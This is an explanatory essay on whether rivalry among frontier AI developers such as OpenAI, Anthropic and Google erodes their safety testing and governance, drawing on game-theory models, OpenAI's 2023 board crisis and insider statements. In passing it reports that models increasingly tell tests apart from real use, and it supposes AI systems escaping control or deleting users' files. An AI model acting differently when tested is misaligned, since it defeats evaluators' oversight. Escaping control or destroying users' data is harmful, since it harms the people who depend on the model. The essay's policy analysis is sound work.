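# Competition among AI developers and the strain it puts on safety governance

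## What the claim says, and how AI companies govern safety

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. A small group of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models and release new ones every few months. Each company has to decide whether a model is safe enough to train, to let its own staff use, and to release. A company's safety governance is the people, rules and procedures it uses to make those decisions.

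Many people inside and outside the industry think competition is weakening that governance. They speak of race dynamics, meaning that each developer's speed depends on how fast it believes its rivals are moving, so even a false rumour of a rival's launch can hurry a company. They fear a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety effort to keep its place and all end up with less of it than they would choose together. Others hope for a race to the top, in which one company's good practice pushes the rest to match it. Some want pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

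The AI industry has long worried that competition could weaken safety. OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid "a competitive race which would make it hard to prioritize safety". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Companies do not always act on this incentive, however.

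The full claim has three links, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. Rivals' moves set a company's schedule.
2. The schedule leaves too little time, or too few staff, for safety checks.
3. The people with authority to stop a release cannot use it.

Rival AI companies tend to launch models at about the same time. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, new models from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reshaped the market within eight days in July 2026. Competition may not explain this timing, since companies that buy the same generation of chips at about the same time may also finish training at about the same time. Better evidence that competition doesn't drive launch dates would be a company that set a date before it knew its rivals' plans and then kept it, or one that held back a finished model while a competitor's launch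 got the attention.

A shorter testing period is weak evidence by itself that safety checks have suffered, because a company can automate its tests or start them on early versions of a model. Evidence that testers completed everything they had planned, and that the plans did not shrink as competition increased, would count against the claim. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that technical progress is outpacing many of the frameworks for evaluation and governance. The same gap could arise with a single developer working quickly, so it does not show that competition is the cause.

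The strongest counterexample to the claim about stopping a release would be a commercially valuable model that somebody halted over the objections of colleagues or investors, and that stayed halted. Cases where nobody tried to stop a release are hard to interpret, because the authority to do so may have been useless or may not have been needed.

The implications depend on which part of the claim is wrong. If rivals do not set the schedule, a company may still be rushing, but its own leaders are responsible. If the checks keep up, the race does little harm to safety. If someone can enforce a stop, the company can at least correct its haste.

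### The developers and the distance between them

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Two other relevant American developers are Meta, which owns Facebook and makes the Muse models, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Artificial Analysis now lists xAI as SpaceXAI.

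China's field is more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and many others also maintain their own models. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This changes the safety question because a developer cannot withdraw a model after thousands of people have copied it.

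The leading models have similar scores. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, about two points above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scores 60. The order also changes. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google also rose on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

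According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-month delay puts a company about three and a half points behind. Four models released between February and April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark, are within little more than three points of one another in Epoch AI's data. The margin of error on each score is wider than that, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, three more months of testing could plausibly have moved a company from the front of that group to the back.

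Chinese developers are further behind. Their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. At least on these averages, an American company that paused for a month would therefore have more to fear from its rivals in California than from Chinese developers.

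### What they compete for

Users can switch models quickly. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and Gul writes that by the end of that month it was among the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. These developers can switch more easily than most customers, and someone who has used ChatGPT for years may not notice who leads an index this month. But customers who do notice have a reason to leave a company that releases its model late.

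Price competition also puts pressure on developers to release models quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 at well under half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A developer can charge a premium only while its model is ahead, so each month of testing shortens the period when the model earns most. But revenue can also be a reason for caution, because a bank or hospital may drop a supplier whose model misbehaves.

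Researchers also matter because they are scarce and can leave for a competitor. Many want to work on the most capable systems, and many hold shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that equity leads staff to push for profit themselves, even in companies that deliberately shielded their boards from shareholders. These employees can lose money as well as prestige when a launch is delayed.

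Investment and computing power are hard to separate, because most of the money goes on chips and data centres. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that this cost is growing by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Rivals' budgets directly affect how much a company thinks it needs. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that others were investing and concluded that the company had to raise more than it had imagined. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an audience that access to capital for computing could decide whether "you are driving a lot of this technological change", according to the *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*.

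Financial pressure can push a company to release a model sooner. A company that is raising money wants a strong model to show investors before the round closes, and a data centre costs money whether or not the model inside it is on sale. Within the company, safety testers compete for computing time with the colleagues who are training the next model.

### Who can stop a model

Procedures differ between companies, and outsiders see only part of them. The usual order runs from tests to the law.

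Staff first test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Some tests are fixed sets of tasks, and others are red-teaming exercises, in which people act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards. The power to act on the results usually belongs to more senior people, but the results can still change a release. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a test that finds no danger less reassuring.

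The company then compares the results with its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and the documents differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and the consequences of crossing them. A framework can require a halt, but a person has to declare that the model has reached the threshold, and the company can usually rewrite its own policy.

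Internal reviewers make that judgement or prepare it for someone else. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review major models before release. Reviewers can hold a model back if the company requires their approval for release, but can only object if it treats their opinion as advice. The public sees the evidence later, in the system card, which reports the model's safety tests and comes out with the model. Google calls it a model card.

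The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to release a model and can often overrule reviewers who want to wait. One executive may be responsible for both the product and its safety. When OpenAI (2023) announced Mira Murati as interim chief executive, it noted that she already led the company's research, product and safety functions. There is also no routine outside check before release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk to accept.

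The board of directors can order executives to wait and replace them if they refuse, but it relies on those same executives for much of what it knows. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and expect them to increase the value of the shares. Anthropic is instead a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also set up a trust that, after certain milestones, has the right to elect three of its five directors. This structure gives legal protection to a cautious board but does not force a board to be cautious. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the people whom a reckless decision might harm have no right to sue under the public benefit statute.

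Outside evaluators can test a model before or after release, if they have access to it. They can warn the company, the government or the public, but they normally cannot forbid anything. They may also have little time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns a Moonshot model released on 16 July, with its downloadable weights due by 27 July. That left the British and American government testers eleven days before the model could spread and no longer be recalled. A newer idea is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators would see problems sooner, but their access alone would not give them a veto.

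The law is the only layer of safety governance that a company cannot waive for itself. Courts and government agencies can block a product, and sometimes the threat of legal action is enough. ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened legal action. But that dispute was about the studios' own rights, and it is less obvious who would sue over a possible future catastrophe. As of February 2026, most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the new official measures they list mainly cover testing, disclosure and incident reporting. Major legislation also takes years to write, and the best models keep improving from month to month in the meantime.

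### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI tried to use its legal structure to resolve the conflict between money and safety. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than it expected to raise under any existing legal form. It therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but their returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

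OpenAI's nonprofit board kept control of the whole organisation and had a legal duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, developing AI for the public's benefit. It owed no such duty to investors, who had signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial interest in the company, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft, by far the largest backer, had no seat on the board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

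Because OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, typically only its directors and the state attorney general could sue over a breach of duty. But the directors could act against management without going to court. The bylaws let a majority of them remove any fellow director in writing, without notice or a formal meeting, and they could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023) called this an idealistic model, "designed to put mission before profit". OpenAI has since changed the model, and according to its *Our structure*, its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

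On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later, under pressure from employees and investors, the board reinstated him.

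## The view that rivalry forces companies to outrun their safeguards

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the four directors who removed Altman, and both left the board when he returned. In May 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that the episode had taught them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought OpenAI had a better chance than any other company of governing itself, because its legal structure put the mission ahead of profit. In their view it failed anyway, so governments should start writing rules instead of relying on companies to restrain themselves.

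A company with no competitors still feels pressure to make a profit, but it can spend three more months on testing without losing customers to anyone. People who blame competition say that rivals take this freedom away, so even leaders who want to be careful end up hurrying.

### How the argument runs

The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Safety work uses time, money and computing power that a company could spend on getting a more capable model out sooner.
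2. The company that releases first gains users, revenue and staff, all of which help it build the next model.
3. A careful company that waits loses those gains to a rival, and the world gets a risky model anyway.
4. Each company therefore trims its safety work to keep its place. Since they all do it, they finish in roughly the order they started in, but with more dangerous models.

Every company described here would have preferred that none of them cut safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

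Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the argument at length in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI. The argument depends on several premises, and they acknowledge that some are uncertain.

One premise is that money spent on safety speeds a company up less than the same money spent elsewhere. The trade-off shrinks to the extent that safety research also makes a model more useful.

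The view also assumes that coming first is worth more than coming second. Askell and her co-authors concede that this may be false. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for clearer regulations, and some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage. Companies have a reason to hurry even if the race has no end and they merely want to stay ahead of one another.

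The rivals must also be close together, because a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The best American models are currently close, with only a few points between them on the main indexes.

The claim that waiting does not make the world safer assumes that rivals would move just as fast without the careful company. This assumption is doubtful if they are hurrying partly because of that company.

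### Why an unsafe product may keep its customers

An obvious objection is that companies already have good reasons to make safe products. If their products hurt people, customers leave, victims sue and governments step in. Askell and colleagues accept this for most industries. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety. Their best explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but they give several reasons to expect weaker pressure on AI companies.

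Buyers know little about what they are buying. A chatbot subscriber cannot check the model, just as an airline passenger cannot check the aircraft's software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The developer may not know much more than the buyer, because neural networks, the kind of software behind these models, are hard to interpret. An overconfident company can therefore underinvest in safety in good faith.

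Companies have much less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who never pay them, and many victims of unsafe products are not customers. Askell and her co-authors mention a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Similarly, biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the defendants, although the court is the customer.

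Other harms come late or are hard to trace. If AI gradually erodes trust in what people read online, no single company is clearly liable. When harm falls on people not yet born, they cannot boycott the company now. A company also can lose no more than it owns, so if a disaster does more damage than that, the company does not pay for the excess.

This reply is convincing for rare, distant or very large harms, but much less so for everyday failures. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and may switch to a competitor. Companies under pressure would therefore probably keep working on reliability while neglecting protections for outsiders, so a good record on reliability is weak evidence that a company protects outsiders.

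The law has also changed since 2019, when hardly any regulation was aimed at AI. But the legislators who led work on three state safety laws for frontier models still think the race is dangerous. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they urged the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Askell and her co-authors treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, but the assumption lets them study the worst case. They warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A manager who is sure that every rival will cut corners can use that belief to justify cutting corners first.

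### What would make it easier to hold back

In their analysis, a company cooperates if it keeps its safety investment at an acceptable level, and defects if it does not. Cooperating companies can still compete on everything else. Each company's choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to its rival cooperating, and on how much it values four outcomes:

- *a*: both companies cooperate
- *b*: it cooperates and its rival defects
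- *c*: it defects and its rival cooperates
- *d*: both defect

Cooperation is the better choice when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The paper lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate: high trust (a higher chance *p* that the other company cooperates), shared upside (a higher payoff *a* when both cooperate), low exposure (a smaller loss *b* from cooperating alone), low advantage (a smaller gain *c* from defecting alone) and shared downside (a lower payoff *d* when both defect). Customers who pay more for safe products raise the value of cooperating, and fines and lawsuits lower the value of defecting.

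Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1, so the company does better by cutting safety however much it trusts its rival. If customers begin to punish a company that is visibly less careful than its competitor, and *c* falls to 2, defecting is worth only *p* + 1, and cooperating is better whenever *p* is above one half. Goodwill between chief executives can then make cooperation the better choice, which it could not do before *c* fell.

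Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a developer may need only a small betrayal to take the lead. Askell and her co-authors cite a promise OpenAI made in 2018 as one way to ease this problem. OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

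Real companies have more than two options and choose more than once. They can cut safety work a little, or cut it without noticing, and their rivals may be unable to tell whether they have kept a promise. But because they deal with each other repeatedly, they can reward restraint and punish cheating. The authors think their one-off game probably makes the problem look harder than it is. This is less reassuring if AI advances so fast that the companies get few further chances to respond to each other.

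### What ChatGPT's release told rivals

Trust depends on what companies can credibly tell one another. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines this through costly signals, which are statements or actions that are believable because they would hurt someone who didn't mean them. The paper came out in October 2023, while Toner was on OpenAI's board, and Altman's anger about it contributed to the dispute there a month later.

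They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a long system card about the risks of GPT-4 in March 2023, but in their view the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had been a stronger signal and overshadowed it. Competitors hurried to catch up, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. They saw this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

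The comparison supports the view that one company's launch can change another company's safety process. It also shows that a company can wait, at least for some months. But Anthropic's restraint did not stop the race, and Anthropic gave it up once a rival had launched.

The example of ChatGPT's launch counts against the claim that holding back achieves nothing. If the launch made other companies hurry, a later one would probably have given everyone more time. A company that justifies its speed by citing its rivals may be one of the reasons they are moving so fast.

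### What insiders have said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. This is direct testimony that product work was crowding out safety research. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because leaders can prefer products to safety without pressure from a competitor. Leike then moved to Anthropic, another frontier developer.

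A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection against retaliation if they spoke about the dangers of AI. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If they were right, a lack of public complaints from staff is not much reassurance.

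Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

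Coxon's argument is close to the one set out above. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

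Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, so it is hard to believe that he was advertising a supposedly all-powerful product, as sceptics often say of such warnings, although he still held some shares in OpenAI. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, a prediction he based on the incentives: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

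Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If so, some of the pressure comes from companies' beliefs about their rivals, and better information could reduce it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His reply does not settle how much of the problem comes from competition and how much from the difficulty of the science.

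On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The companies' responses that September went further.

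The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, with comments from people who had signed it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition favours whoever is "willing to move fastest" and take the greatest risks. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development.

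An early count put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, using rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. These are small minorities, though they include many senior people, and nobody knows what the colleagues who didn't sign think. The statement is good evidence that people near the top of several competing companies feel unable to slow down alone, but it doesn't establish that any company cut a particular safety test short.

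### How a panel of experts ranked the danger

The view also has support outside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same incentive to release before a less cautious rival does. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much experts worry about this incentive. Their survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

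The experts rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities tied for the highest score, at 3.49. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance.

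These numbers reflect the panel's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The survey also defined competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that increases the risk of unsafe releases. The experts were therefore judging how bad such a race would be, and their scores do not establish whether competition makes companies less careful.

The experts were more hopeful about a future with what the survey called pragmatic mitigations. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but put competitive dynamics between 5% and 10%. However, they were asked to assume that the mitigations would be adopted, and a company that fears losing ground to its rivals has a reason not to adopt them first.

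## The view that leaders and company design are to blame

Some critics of OpenAI blame what went wrong there in 2023 mainly on the people who ran the company and the structure they had built, rather than on competitors. If these critics are right, a truce between AI companies would not have helped OpenAI's board. Other writers accept that AI companies are racing but say that the companies have chosen to, and that their leaders describe the choice as a necessity. In that case, a truce may be easier to reach than the companies say.

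### The chief executive and the board

Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, made the case against OpenAI's leadership ten days after Altman's firing. Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, wrote that a nonprofit's directors have cause to act if they think the chief executive is failing the mission. Altman admitted that he had not stayed close enough to his board to prevent the crisis. He was also starting two other companies, which Skeet took as some evidence that OpenAI was not his absolute priority.

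Skeet also criticised the directors. The tension had lasted for much of the year. Skeet thought that Toner's paper comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could breach a director's duty of loyalty, and that Toner should have resigned before writing it.

Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, published three days after the firing, puts more emphasis on the company's structure. Microsoft had given OpenAI $1 billion in 2019, formally to spend as it saw fit. But OpenAI had to keep raising money to hire staff and train larger models, which gave Microsoft practical influence that wasn't in the bylaws. Departures had shrunk the board to six people, only three of them from outside the company. Those three and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had enough votes to remove Altman, but most employees sided with him.

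Directors rely on executives for information, so a chief executive who tells them too little can also leave them unsure what to ask. The dispute over Altman's candour was partly about this.

The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blames Altman's desire for growth at all costs and a nonprofit structure that could not resist rich investors. Investors can want growth from a monopoly too, so this criticism is more about money than competition.

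On this view, OpenAI would have failed its board even if it had been the only AI company in the world. Some of the company's history fits this view. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first needed outside investors because its researchers had noticed that larger language models worked better, and it wanted to build one. After ChatGPT came out, the company moved computing power away from its research groups because of demand from customers rather than pressure from rivals, and this strengthened the employees who wanted to sell products faster.

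This view is less able to explain how the dispute ended. Hundreds of employees could credibly threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Without another company that wanted their skills, they would have had much less bargaining power. Bad leadership may have started the dispute while competition for staff helped to settle it.

### What this explanation predicts

If leaders and company design matter most, companies facing the same rivals should behave differently. Replacing the chief executive, or giving the board its own staff and sources of information, should change what a company does even if its competitors stay the same. If rivalry matters most, companies should behave more alike as the gaps between them close, whoever is in charge. Anthropic held back Claude while OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which fits the leadership explanation, but Anthropic's later release of Claude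 fits it less well.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because two companies with the same rivals can be under different pressure. Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses, whereas a start-up needs its next round of investment. Differences in behavior that seem to reflect the companies' character may therefore only reflect their finances.

This explanation also risks hindsight bias, because any board that loses a fight looks badly designed afterwards. It is more convincing if its supporters can say in advance which boards will fail, such as those that depend on the chief executive for information and have no support among the staff.

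### Talk of a race

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI companies "kind of have to race" because, if a competitor is racing and you are not, "they will crush you". Conn also interviewed the psychologist Joshua Greene, who called cutting corners on safety selfish. Greene thought it makes sense only for people who expect a disproportionate share of the benefits.

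Talk of an AI race can itself be dangerous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative and of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the rhetoric, since research groups in industry were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. But they thought researchers had a part in responding to these risks, and they looked for ways to describe the rush that would encourage collaboration.

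Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a September 2025 article in The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, calling the supposed race between the US and China to build AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Ó hÉigeartaigh making the stronger claim that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

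Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples of how companies have used the story. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

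The evidence about China is more mixed than the word "fiction" suggests. Transformer points out that the country's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. But the five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, even though their companies have far less money than the American ones.

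Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that companies compete. The headline of the Wire China article goes on to describe American companies as racing. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes the real race as one among mostly American companies that "is being run against each other". This undermines an excuse that American developers often give their own government, but it does not show that OpenAI can ignore competition from Google.

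### Why a selfish company might slow down

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, goes further and questions whether moving fast is in a company's own interest. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity often respond by trying to build a safer one first. Grace thought they should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one.

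In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win. Grace's 2023 essay in Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, argues that the AI itself may win an AI race, in which case the company that built it loses along with everyone else. Grace compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them decides to sprint, confident of being more careful than someone else who might sprint anyway.

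A simple inequality shows when sprinting makes sense for a selfish company. Take coming second as the baseline, and let:

- *G* be how much better it is to come first safely
- *D* be how much worse a catastrophe is
- *f* be how much hurrying raises the chance of coming first safely
- *r* be how much hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe

Hurrying pays only if

*f* × *G* > *r* × *D*

If the company's leaders are sure that whoever wins the race will lose control of the AI, they see no safe way to win. So *f* is zero, and they have no reason to race, however large the prize looks.

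Most leaders are less certain than that. Suppose the value of a safe win, *G*, is 1 and the harm from catastrophe, *D*, is 10, and that hurrying adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 5 points to the chance of catastrophe. The expected gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.5, so even a purely selfish company should slow down. But if a rival is already rushing and catastrophe will probably happen anyway, the company's own hurry may add only one point to the danger. The expected loss falls to 0.1, and the company should hurry. A leader who thinks the company is much safer than its rival may even believe that hurrying reduces the danger.

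Grace's argument shows that slowing down can be in a company's own interest, but not that it always is. That depends on facts that companies dispute, such as how much a delay would improve safety and whether rivals would slow down in response.

The size of the prize is also uncertain. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They admit that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades. A leader who expects AI to speed up its own development could also estimate a much higher *G*, though Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this.

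The best reply to Grace is in the Time essay itself. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors looking for fame and fortune might care a great deal, so for them *G* is large. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible will also put *r* close to zero and see an ordinary commercial race.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions may be playing aggressively, but they are making a mistake if all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, cities that hurry to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do are competing, but they don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace worries that people will take the hurry as proof that nobody could ever agree to stop.

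### If believing in a race is enough

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues warn that belief in an AI race can make people feel obliged to cut corners, whether or not the race is real. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. When one country spends more on AI to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and spends more too, and each then has evidence that it was right to worry.

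AI companies can push each other into a race by mistake. Imagine that OpenAI hears a false rumour that Google is about to release a model, and brings its own launch forward. Google now has a real reason to hurry, so the race will continue even if OpenAI learns that the rumour was false.

The strongest reason to keep blaming rivalry is that pressure from bad information is still competitive pressure, even if most of the pressure may arise that way. Companies cannot see inside their competitors, so they always act on beliefs about them. A false rumour about Google could not hurry a company that had no competitors.

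Those who blame leaders can answer that executives decide which rumours to check and which to repeat. Arbel and Tokson suggest that a race may put real pressure on a developer or give it a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. One way to tell which is to look at what a company does when a feared rival turns out to be far behind. A company that restores the testing time it had cut was probably responding to the rival, but if it cites another rival and keeps the same schedule, its leaders probably wanted to move fast anyway.

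### Whether competition picks the leaders

Even if leaders are to blame, competition may determine which leaders a company gets. Investors may give more money to executives who promise to move quickly, and ambitious researchers may prefer to work for them. Cautious executives would then run smaller companies or lose their jobs, and most leaders of frontier companies would be people who favor speed.

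OpenAI's history offers some support for this view. According to Scientific American's opinion piece, financial interests put Altman back in power. Understanding AI criticized the company's structure but doubted that a slower OpenAI could work, because without aggressive sales it could not afford hundreds of leading researchers or billions of dollars for training. If OpenAI declined, Microsoft and Google would gain power, and they might care even less about safety.

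Rendall and colleagues worry that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. They also mention the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all. If ten developers each judge whether a model is safe to build, and any of them can build it alone, the most optimistic one decides. Its chief executive may sincerely believe the model is safe, and the other nine could not prevent a mistake by being careful themselves.

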